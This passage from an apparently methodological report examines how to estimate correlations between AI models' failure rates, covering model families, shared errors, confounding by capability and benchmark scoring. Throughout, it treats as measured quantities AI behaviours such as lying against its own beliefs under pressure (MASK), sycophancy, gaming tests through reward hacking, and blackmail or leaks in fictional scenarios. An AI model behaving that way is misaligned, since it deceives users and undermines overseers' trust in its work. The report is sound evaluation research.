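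Africa and Irving deny that a single dimension from good to evil exists "either in life or in AI models". If it did, developers would only have to fix a model's position on it. They hope that about a thousand dimensions might describe how behaviours depend on each other, far fewer than the trillions of weights in a large model. They also worry that correcting a model along those dimensions could push bad behaviour into others that nobody is measuring. The figure of a thousand is not an estimate, and their post offers no measurement that rules out a single dimension. The three factors that Hunter and colleagues found within variants of one model are more direct evidence on that point.

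Petrova and Burden's result is compatible with this view because it concerns a different kind of dimension. Africa and Irving consider how training could change a model. Petrova and Burden measured how 24 released models happened to differ, and with 24 models they could have found at most 23 dimensions. If developers all try to make their models more honest, less manipulative and harder to attack, but some do more of this than others, the models may lie close to a single line even in a space of a thousand dimensions. Training on a narrow fault could still move any one of them off that line.

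## How many independent models there are

Nine developers made the 24 models in Petrova and Burden's study, and six of those developers made 21 of the models. The usual formulas for the uncertainty of a correlation assume that the models are independent. But if a developer's four models are near copies of one another, testing all four gives little more information than testing one. The effective number of models is the number of independent models that would give as much information as the sample, and it can be far below the number tested.

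### Where the models come from

Most statistical inference assumes a random sample from some population. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) identifies the number of observations as an immediate challenge for factor analysis of language models, because the method needs a sample drawn from a population of respondents. The available models are also not a random sample. Researchers test whatever companies have released, and many of those models are related to one another.

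The most closely related models share weights, because one developer has trained another's model further. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces these family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and reports that models in the same family have more traits in common. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) found that 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B belonged to six family trees, each starting from a single base model. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B.

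Models that share no weights can still share training data. Developers train on much of the same public web text, and some train on other models' answers. Stanford researchers made Alpaca in 2023 by training Meta's Llama on answers from an OpenAI model. Outsiders often can't tell how much training data two models share. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face and found that models with disclosed training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

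In the same records, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads of open models before late 2022, but their share has since fallen sharply. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the LM Studio community had the largest share of downloads, 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Alibaba's Qwen. The LM Studio community mostly repackages other developers' models, so counting names exaggerates the variety. These figures include image and speech models but leave out closed models such as Claude, for which the make-up of published test samples is a better guide.

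Developers also choose which models to release, and that choice alone can create a correlation. Suppose two failures are unrelated, each model has an even chance of a high or a low rate of each, and a company withholds any model with high rates of both. A third of the released models then have low rates of both failures, a third have a high rate of only the first, and a third have a high rate of only the second. Across these models, the correlation between the two rates is −0.5.

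A company may also train many variants of a model and publish only one. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 variants of a seven-billion-parameter model, which differed in ways such as the mixture of training data and the random seed. The correlation between any two variants' results on the same questions was 0.85 to 0.94, so a researcher who had tested one variant would have learned little more by testing a second.

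### Error overlap and between-model correlation

Those correlations of 0.85 to 0.94 compare two models across many questions, whereas a between-model correlation compares two failures across many models. Because people call both "correlations between models", this report calls the comparison across questions "error overlap".

| | Error overlap | Between-model correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | Two models | Two failures |
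| One data point | A question | A model |
| A high value means | The two models err on the same questions | Models with more of one failure have more of the other |

Models that fail on the same prompts do not necessarily have correlated rates of different failures, and the reverse is also true. Two models may invent sources equally often but on entirely different prompts. A set of models may also err on much the same questions while their rates of sycophancy and of invented sources are unrelated.

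Error overlap is evidence about how far to trust a between-model correlation. If one model gives the same answers as another on every prompt, the two models have the same value for both failure rates, and their points coincide on the scatter plot. The second model then adds no evidence about the correlation.

Overlap that all models share does no harm of this kind. A prompt that fools every model raises every model's failure rate by the same amount, and a correlation ignores such a shift. What lowers the effective number of models is that members of a family resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the sample. (Universal overlap does make it less likely that a result will hold for some future model trained very differently.)

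### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured error overlap among several hundred models. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one on Hugging Face and one from Stanford's HELM project. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. This avoids counting two good models as similar merely because both are usually right.

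| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of a shared developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of a shared architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

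The regression estimates the effects of these characteristics together, so the effect of accuracy does not arise just because good models come from the same few companies. On HELM, accuracy has a far larger effect than a shared developer. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. The more accurate models again had more similar errors, but the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

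These estimates may be less precise than they appear. The 349 models form 60,726 pairs, and each model belongs to 348 of them, so a regression that treated the pairs as independent would understate the standard errors. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* warns of the same problem with the 190 pairs formed by its 20 variants.

Knowing who developed two models is also an imperfect guide to whether they are related. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, both got about 22% of the HELM questions wrong, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A researcher who grouped models by company would count them as independent.

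Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure called error consistency,

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, k is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

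Goel and colleagues cited an earlier argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, and that mistakes can therefore serve as a proxy for mechanisms. Inferring similar mechanisms from similar mistakes is weaker, since two models might miss the same badly worded question for different reasons.

Similarity between models can also affect how failures are measured. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for accuracy, similarity and marks still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Such a judge could shift a whole model family's measured rates together on every failure it scores, which would make models in that family look even more alike.

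Models' forecasting errors are also highly correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about events that had since been decided. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The models may have known some outcomes from training, but the average correlation was about the same, 0.78, after excluding the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty. Spiro concluded that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise", and suggested overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes.

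That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without having learned anything from each other or from a common source. Spiro's comparison with human forecasters, whose errors he reported typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, supports the conclusion somewhat, but the human figures come from other research, not from people answering these 568 questions.

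### Question difficulty as a rival explanation

Surprising outcomes make all forecasters wrong together, and hard questions do the same to models in a test. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that much of the published evidence of excess agreement depends on ignoring this. They reanalysed the same two leaderboards, with 72 models on 14,042 questions from HELM and 451 models on 11,994 questions from Hugging Face. Their method was item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

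P = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

where θ_j is the model's ability, d_i describes how easy the question is, a_i describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues fitted this model and measured how far the remaining errors of each pair still correlated.

With every question set to the same difficulty, the remaining correlations were strong, as in the earlier studies. When difficulty could vary, most of them shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had dismissed difficulty as a major confounder because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. But they were checking the trend with accuracy, while Jo and colleagues were asking about the overall level of agreement.

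The result also depended on which models were in the analysis. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models from HELM, those models showed almost no excess agreement, but they showed more as other developers' models were added. This happened because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models in a sample fail on the same questions, the method attributes those failures to difficulty rather than to similarity between the models. Jo and colleagues found the same pattern with 40 closely related programs that predicted people's incomes. The programs appeared to err independently when analyzed on their own, and their similarity showed up only after other types of program were added.

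They also proved that a rich enough set of hidden factors can make any pattern of agreement look independent. If m models can each be right or wrong on a question, there are 2^m possible combinations of results. However often each combination occurs, one can always divide the questions into at most 2^m hidden types so that the models' results are independent within every type. The simplest way is to treat each combination as its own type. Each model's result is then the same for every question in a type, so the results are trivially independent.

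If two models are both right on 70% of questions and both wrong on the other 30%, one may have copied the other. Alternatively, there may be two types of question, one that any such model gets right and one that any such model gets wrong. The answers alone fit both explanations equally well, so a researcher has to decide in advance which shared influences are compatible with treating the models as independent, and defend that choice.

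One way to make that decision is to measure difficulty by how much people disagree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between the sentences in 1,000 pairs, each of which 100 people had already labelled. The errors of two models correlated at 0.39 on average. Kohli sorted the pairs into three levels of human disagreement, then shuffled each model's errors within each level. The shuffled errors correlated at only 0.06, so difficulty for people accounted for little of the overlap. A question that every model but hardly any person gets wrong is hard by Jo and colleagues' definition and easy by Kohli's. Kohli's definition seems more useful to someone who wants to replace human judges with AI ones, because they need to know about mistakes that only models share.

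The dispute matters less for between-model correlations, because difficulty that all models share shifts all their rates together. Resemblance within model families matters more, and Jo and colleagues found evidence of it. When they estimated two abilities for each Hugging Face model instead of one, the models formed clusters. Common contributors and development pipelines apparently explained the clusters, while strengths in particular subjects did not.

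### Calculating the effective number

Suppose a sample has n models in families of m. Let ρ_x be the correlation between two members of the same family in their rates of failure x, taken over many families, and let ρ_y be the same for failure y. Both would be 1 if siblings always had identical rates, and 0 if siblings were no more alike than strangers. The effective number of models is then approximately

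n_eff = n / (1 + (m−1) ρ_x ρ_y)

To see why, rescale both rates to mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the two failures are unrelated. The estimated correlation is then roughly the average of x_i y_i over the models. The variance of that average is 1/n² times a sum over all pairs of models, including each model paired with itself. A model paired with itself contributes 1, each of its m−1 siblings contributes ρ_x ρ_y, and models from other families contribute 0. The sum is n(1 + (m−1)ρ_x ρ_y), so the variance is (1 + (m−1)ρ_x ρ_y)/n, compared with 1/n for n independent models.

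The two correlations are multiplied because sibling models provide redundant evidence about the relation only if they resemble each other in both failures. If siblings have similar rates of sycophancy but unrelated rates of invented sources, then ρ_y is 0, so the product is 0 and the siblings provide as much evidence about the relation as unrelated models would.

With 24 models in families of four and ρ_x = ρ_y = 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.92, and 24/2.92 is about 8.2. The standard way to get a 95% interval for a correlation r is to convert r to ½ ln((1+r)/(1−r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(n−3), and convert back. For r = 0.6, 24 independent models give an interval from 0.26 to 0.81. With 8.2 in place of 24, the interval runs from −0.16 to 0.91, which includes zero.

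The value of 0.8 is realistic, because the developers' averages in the 24-model study imply roughly that for siblings' overall scores. The value might be lower for individual failures, partly because their rates contain more measurement error.

| Sample, with ρ_x = ρ_y = 0.8 | Models | Effective number | 95% interval for r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 families of 4 | 24 | 8.2 | −0.16 to 0.91 |
| 6 families of 10 | 60 | 8.9 | −0.11 to 0.91 |
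| 12 families of 2 | 24 | 14.6 | 0.12 to 0.85 |
| 24 families of 1 | 24 | 24 | 0.26 to 0.81 |

Testing 36 more models from the same six families barely raises the effective number of independent models, which cannot exceed 6/0.64, or about 9.4, however many models are added from those families. Spreading 24 models across 12 families raises it much more, but only a limited number of companies train large models from scratch.

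The formula is a rough guide. It assumes that families are equal in size and independent of each other, but the findings on accuracy cast doubt on the second assumption. It was also derived for the case where the two failures are unrelated, so the intervals around 0.6 are approximate.

Studies of AI judges use a similar formula for a different purpose. Kohli calculated k / (1 + (k−1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, and concluded that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports that 21 judges were worth about 2.6, with error correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2.

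These numbers do not carry over to between-model correlations. A mistake that all judges share spoils a vote however many take part, but it does not change the differences between their failure rates. Thirty-two models that count as two independent votes could therefore count as many more than two independent points in a scatter plot of failure rates. The gap between 0.53 and 0.34 is more relevant, because it shows that models in the same family resemble each other beyond what all models share.

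### Correcting for family resemblance

The mildest correction is to cluster the standard errors by model family. This leaves the correlation unchanged but calculates its uncertainty by adding up each family's contributions and treating the family totals as the independent units. Models in the same family can then resemble each other to any degree, and there is no need to estimate ρ_x or ρ_y. However, the method needs many families, preferably dozens. With six or nine, it tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

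Including family effects also changes the estimate to r_within, the correlation among models from the same laboratory. This removes any real effect of a training recipe that all of a laboratory's models share, and laboratories with only one model contribute nothing to the estimate.

The differences between siblings may also be too small to measure well. If ρ_x is 0.8, only about a fifth of the variance lies within families. A failure rate of 20% measured over 200 episodes has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, which may be as large as the real gap between two siblings. The measured correlation within families would then be close to zero even if the true failure rates were closely related.

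Both corrections treat all siblings as equally close, although a minor update is much closer to its predecessor than to a newly trained model from the same company. Anthropology met a similar problem in 1889, when Francis Galton objected to treating societies as independent cases when they had inherited or borrowed customs from one another. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) recounts how anthropologists, biologists and linguists first responded by choosing balanced samples of unrelated cases. For AI models, that could mean keeping one model per family, which would discard most of the data. With six families, the 95% interval for r = 0.6 would run from −0.41 to 0.95.

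In 1985, the biologist Joseph Felsenstein published a method that keeps all the cases. In his worst case, 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. If the groups happen to differ in both body size and brain size, the 40 points show a correlation that rests on a single difference between two ancestors. Felsenstein's method starts with pairs of sister species on a family tree. For each pair, it takes the difference in each trait and divides it by √(v_1 + v_2), where v_1 and v_2 are the lengths of the two branches since the species separated. Whatever the sisters inherited from their common ancestor cancels out. The method then replaces the pair with an estimate of that ancestor and continues down the tree. A tree of n species yields n−1 independent differences, and the researcher correlates those instead of the original values.

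The method assumes that traits drift randomly and that larger changes take longer branches. These assumptions may not hold for AI models, since a developer can greatly change a model's rate of sycophancy in one round of training. The method also requires a single tree that connects all the cases. According to *Computational Typology* (2025), linguists cannot apply these methods across several language families, because their trees do not join separate families. AI models present the same problem, as the six separate trees of Llama-7B models show.

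Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, got around the missing links by building trees from what models write. They gave 111 open and 45 closed models the beginnings of passages of mathematics or computer code and compared the continuations. They treated each beginning as a gene and each continuation as a variant of that gene. The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P_1 P_2 / √(Σ P_1² × Σ P_2²)

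where P_1 and P_2 are the probabilities that each model gives to a continuation, and the sums run over all beginnings and continuations. The distance between the models is −log S, and a standard algorithm from genetics turns the distances into a tree. On mathematical text, 128 beginnings with 32 continuations each were enough for a good compromise between cost and precision. The method correctly recovered the known relations among five models from the Mistral family, and it sorted most of the others into their families.

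The distances also helped predict performance. Yax and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the distances and benchmark scores of all model families except one, then tested it on the remaining family. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average. This supports the worry about independence, since models that write alike also tend to score alike.

PhyloLM builds a tree of models but does not use it to correct correlations, and using its trees in Felsenstein's method would raise further problems. In biology the common ancestors are usually extinct, but PhyloLM's sample included both Mistral 7B and its descendants, and the algorithm placed Mistral 7B at the end of a branch as if it were their cousin. Some models combine the weights of two parents, which a simple tree cannot represent. Chat services add hidden text to the prompt, so Yax and colleagues had to analyse most closed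 models separately.

A more basic problem is that models can write alike without common descent. The tree mixed the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families together, probably because their developers had trained them on versions of the same web collection. For a study of failure rates, it may be right to count such models as relatives. But capable models from different developers also make similar mistakes. If they write alike simply because they are capable, the tree would group them together, and the correction would remove some of the differences the researcher wanted to explain.

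## Safety benchmarks that rise and fall with general capability

Models from different families can still resemble each other because they are about equally capable. A more capable model knows more facts and notices more traps in a prompt, so several of its failure rates may be low even if no internal mechanism links those failures. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first large study of how closely safety benchmarks follow capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

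### The capability score

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models on twelve capability benchmarks covering exam knowledge, mathematics, logic and common sense. They computed the first principal component of these scores, as Petrova and Burden later did for behaviours, and used each model's value on it as its capability score. The component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. The chat models' capability scores ranged from −7.56 for Alibaba's smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

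Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw scores, between the capability score and each safety benchmark. They reversed some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

| Safety benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability, chat models |
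|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | judges everyday moral cases as people do | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | gives answers that users prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | decides alike for different social groups | 0.33 |
| GCG attacks | resists attack strings found by automated search | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | does less harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
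| Sycophancy | does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Most of the benchmarks at the top test what a model knows, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. Ren and colleagues pointed out this difference but warned against relying on it without measuring the correlation with capability. That correlation can differ even between two halves of one benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated with capability at 0.77 on questions whose text contains the answer and at −0.37 on questions whose text leaves it open.

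Sometimes the scoring formula explains the correlation. The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. For a model with confidence C that is right in a share p(C) of such cases, the score splits into

E[(p(C) − C)²] + E[p(C)(1 − p(C))]

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and a second term that falls as the model becomes more accurate. Two perfectly calibrated models, one always 90% confident and the other always 60% confident, both have zero calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better). Across chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 when measured by calibration error alone. The Brier score may still be a good way to compare two calibration methods on one model, because the model's accuracy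 then hardly changes.

Ren and colleagues concluded that a benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capability probably measures capability. That is clearly right for QuALITY, which is a reading test. For other benchmarks, greater capability may make models behave more safely, and the correlation alone cannot show whether it does or whether the benchmark only measures capability.

### Results with newer models

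These results come from an earlier generation of models. All the language models were open models from 2024 or earlier, and eight of the 26 chat models were Qwen-1.5 models of different sizes. Scores on capability benchmarks are still correlated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 such benchmarks.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models from 31 families on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics and bias correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. So did benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour, but their correlation with capability was negative. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Benchmarks scored by an AI judge also resembled each other more than benchmarks of the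 same concept did. A shared scoring method is therefore another possible cause of correlation between benchmarks, as is training aimed at a benchmark's format, and adjusting for capability does not remove either.

Tests of how models act have mostly found weaker correlations with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. In *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational use, the correlation between safety and general capability was −0.35, but this is based on nine models, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.82 to 0.41.

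In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Across 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The researchers then added more models, for a total of about 40, and the correlations became −0.16 and 0.34. These changes may be due to chance, since the intervals for both changes include zero.

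The correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy may have changed from negative to positive. In 2024, more capable models were more sycophantic. Among Petrova and Burden's frontier models, resistance to sycophancy had a loading of 0.885 on the general alignment factor, which correlated with capability at 0.72. If both figures held for the same models, resistance to sycophancy would correlate with capability at 0.31 or higher. The two sycophancy tests were very different, so developers' training may explain only part of the apparent reversal.

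### Capability as a common cause

When a developer makes a model larger and trains it on more text, the model may answer more truthfully because it has learned more facts. It may also resist more misleading prompts because it is better at detecting contradictions in a prompt. A causal diagram of this case would have arrows from capability to both failures but none between them, so training the model to resist misleading prompts would not correct its factual errors.

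If the relations are linear, the correlation between the two failures in this diagram is the product of their correlations with capability. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with capability at 0.82 and 0.81, so they would correlate with each other at about 0.67 even if they had nothing else in common.

The partial correlation measures what remains after adjusting for a third quantity. For failure rates x and y and capability z,

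r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

The partial correlation is the correlation between the parts of x and y that a straight-line fit on capability does not predict. Suppose the two failures correlate at 0.64, and each correlates at −0.8 with capability because capable models fail less. The numerator is 0.64 − (−0.8)(−0.8) = 0 and the denominator is √(0.36 × 0.36) = 0.36, so the partial correlation is 0. Among models of equal capability, those with more of one failure would not tend to have more of the other. The result would be the same if both correlations with capability were +0.8. If the two failures had instead correlated at 0.80, the partial correlation would have been 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44.

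Controlling for an imperfect measure of capability removes only part of the correlation that capability causes between failures. If the measured score correlates at 0.9 with true capability, each failure in the example will correlate with the score at only −0.72, and the partial correlation between them will be 0.25 instead of zero.

Across Petrova and Burden's models, the 37 behaviours correlated at 0.54 on average. If capability is related to the behaviours only through the general factor, it contributes roughly half of that average (0.54 × 0.72² = 0.28). Controlling for capability would then leave a partial correlation of (0.54 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or about 0.36. Capability could thus explain much of the general factor, but probably not all of it.

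Some correlations remain after adjusting for general capability. Wang and colleagues adjusted for MMLU and GPQA scores across 19 models and found a correlation of 0.72 between resistance to jailbreaks and safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model with access to tools carries out harmful tasks. The interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled whole developers to account for similarities between models from the same developer. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is better evidence that the tests agree than that two different failures share a mechanism.

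A comparison within models avoids some of these difficulties. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, scores on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated at −0.47 with the success rate of attacks. Subtracting the average for each model and each language brought the correlation to −0.03. A model that was unusually competent in one language was therefore no harder to attack in that language. However, each MMLU score came from 500 questions, so its standard error was roughly 1.5 percentage points, which may be as large as the differences that remained after the subtraction.

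### When capability is a step on the causal path

Adjusting for capability can also hide a real mechanism. Suppose some models often ignore the error messages their programming tools return. They solve fewer tasks as a result, and a model that cannot solve a task honestly may be more likely to game its tests. If so, ignoring errors increases reward hacking by lowering capability. Training a model to heed error messages would then make it hack less, so the two failures are linked within each model.

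If each arrow has a correlation of −0.8, the two failures again correlate at 0.64 and the partial correlation is again zero. All three correlations match those in the common-cause example, so no analysis of them can determine which diagram is right. A researcher who adjusts for capability and concludes that the link between the failures was spurious has assumed that the common-cause diagram is correct.

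Persuasion is a likely case. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), a large study with human participants found that bigger models were more persuasive, but that most of their advantage disappeared after accounting for basic task completion, such as staying on topic. People who talk to the bigger model will still be persuaded more often, and if that is because it stays on topic, the adjustment shows how size increases persuasion.

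Experiments on copies of one model could distinguish the two diagrams.

| Change to the model | If capability is a common cause | If capability is a step on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Train it to heed error messages | Capability and reward hacking stay the same | Capability rises and reward hacking falls |
| Raise its capability by other means | It ignores fewer errors and hacks less | It hacks less but ignores errors as often |

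Records of episodes would also help test whether capability is a step on the causal path to reward hacking. If it is, reward hacking should be most frequent in episodes where the model ignored an error and got stuck.

Capability can also be a by-product of something else that reduces failures. For example, a habit of checking its own work might raise a model's capability scores and lower both of its failure rates. If the habit correlates at −0.8 with each failure rate and at 0.9 with capability, and capability itself has no effect on the failures, the partial correlation between the two failure rates after adjusting for capability is 0.25, the same as for a common cause with an imperfect measure of capability. A small correlation that remains after adjustment may therefore come from a mechanism worth finding or from a poor capability test.

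### Separating lies from mistakes

The correlation with capability also depends on what counts as a failure. A false statement may be a mistake or a lie, and a test that only compares answers with the facts does not distinguish them. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated the two with about 1,500 examples. For each example, they asked the model about a fact several times in neutral terms and counted consistent answers as its belief. They also gave the model a prompt that pressured it to state something false, such as an instruction to write misleading publicity. They counted the model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted its belief, and as inaccurate if its belief was false. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is therefore honest but inaccurate.

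Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. A benchmark that counted only false answers could easily have made bigger models look more honest.

Honesty scores also depend on how the failure is defined. Ren and colleagues defined honesty as the share of examples without a lie, so a model that evades the question or has no stable belief counts as honest. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in only 13.1% of examples, the lowest rate of any model. But it stated its belief in only 13.9%, and in the remaining 73% it evaded or had no stable belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied more often, in 26.6% of examples, but also stated its belief more often, in 47.6%. The published scores of 32 models allow a comparison of three definitions of the failure.

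| What counts as a failure | Correlation of the failure rate with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contradicting its belief, out of all examples | 0.70 |
| Contradicting its belief, out of examples in which it either stated or contradicted it | 0.54 |
| Anything other than stating its belief | −0.21 |

More accurate models fail more often under the first two definitions and slightly less often under the third, though with 32 models a correlation of −0.21 is not distinguishable from zero. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found that the negative correlation between honesty and computing power weakened when they left out examples for which a model had no belief, and disappeared when they counted a model as dishonest if it lied at least once in ten attempts.

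A benchmark's correlation with general capability can also depend on how the answers are scored. R-Judge asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. In the study by Wang and colleagues, MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with R-Judge's official score, F1, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly. F1 gives no direct credit for labelling safe records correctly. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models.

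### How the choice of models changes the correlation

If capability causes a correlation between two failures, the correlation will be weaker among models of similar capability. Statisticians call this restriction of range. In the earlier example, capability accounts for 0.64 of the variance of each failure rate, and the other 0.36 has other causes. Now choose models whose capability has only u times the original standard deviation. The correlation between the failures becomes

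r = (0.64u² + c) / (0.64u² + 0.36)

where c is the covariance that does not come from capability. With no other link, c is 0. If the failures trade off against each other among equally capable models, c is negative. A partial correlation of −0.3, for instance, makes it −0.3 × 0.36 = −0.108.

| Spread of capability in the sample | Correlation with no other link | Correlation with a trade-off |
|---|---|---|
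| Full | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Half | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| One fifth | 0.07 | −0.21 |

In the column with a trade-off, the sign changes even though every model works exactly as before. Refusal may involve such a trade-off. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

On MASK, accuracy and lying correlate at 0.70 across all 32 models but at −0.37 across the 13 with accuracy above 70%. Accuracy varies less in the smaller set, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points compared with 18 in the full set. This restriction of range alone would reduce the correlation to about 0.2, but would not make it negative. The negative sign comes from Anthropic's two models, which were the most accurate and among those that lied least. Without them, the correlation in the smaller set is about zero.

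The 26 chat models of 2024 ranged from half a billion parameters to 180 billion. Several of the later studies tested mainly frontier models, whose capabilities are closer together. This alone would weaken their correlations with capability, so a correlation like the 0.10 in *PropensityBench* does not refute the earlier results.

Small samples can produce similar changes by chance. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

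The same problem affects how researchers validate new benchmarks. They usually check whether a new benchmark ranks models much as an established one does. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, found that the result depends on which models the researchers compare, how many they include, and whether they look at the whole ranking or only the top. Another version of the paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, draws on more than 40 benchmarks. Two benchmarks may agree well over a wide range of models and still disagree about which of the best five is safest. A customer choosing among those five needs the correlation within that group, but five models are far too few to estimate it.

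## Trends that reverse within groups of similar networks

Simpson's paradox, which reversed the trend among the nine invented models, also occurs in real neural networks. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found it among about 150 image classifiers from a contest at NeurIPS 2020, a machine learning conference. The contestants had to find a measure that predicts how accurate a network will be on new images. Martin and Mahoney tried to do this using only the networks' weights.

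### The scale and shape of a network's weights

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, which stretches some inputs more than others. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squares of the stretching factors. The log spectral norm measures the scale of the weights. It is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue in each layer, averaged over all layers.

The other measure, alpha, describes the shape of the whole spectrum of eigenvalues. In most well-trained networks, the number of eigenvalues of size λ falls off roughly as λ^−α when λ is large. Eigenvalues near 20 are a quarter as common as those near 10 when alpha is 2, and a sixteenth as common when alpha is 4. A small alpha means a layer has a long tail of unusually large eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney take this as a sign that the layer has learned correlations of many different sizes from the data. Doubling every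 weight in a network multiplies each eigenvalue by four, which adds 0.6 to the log spectral norm (in base 10) but leaves alpha unchanged.

Classical learning theory suggests that networks with a smaller norm should do better on new data, and Martin and Mahoney's theory predicts the same for networks with a smaller alpha.

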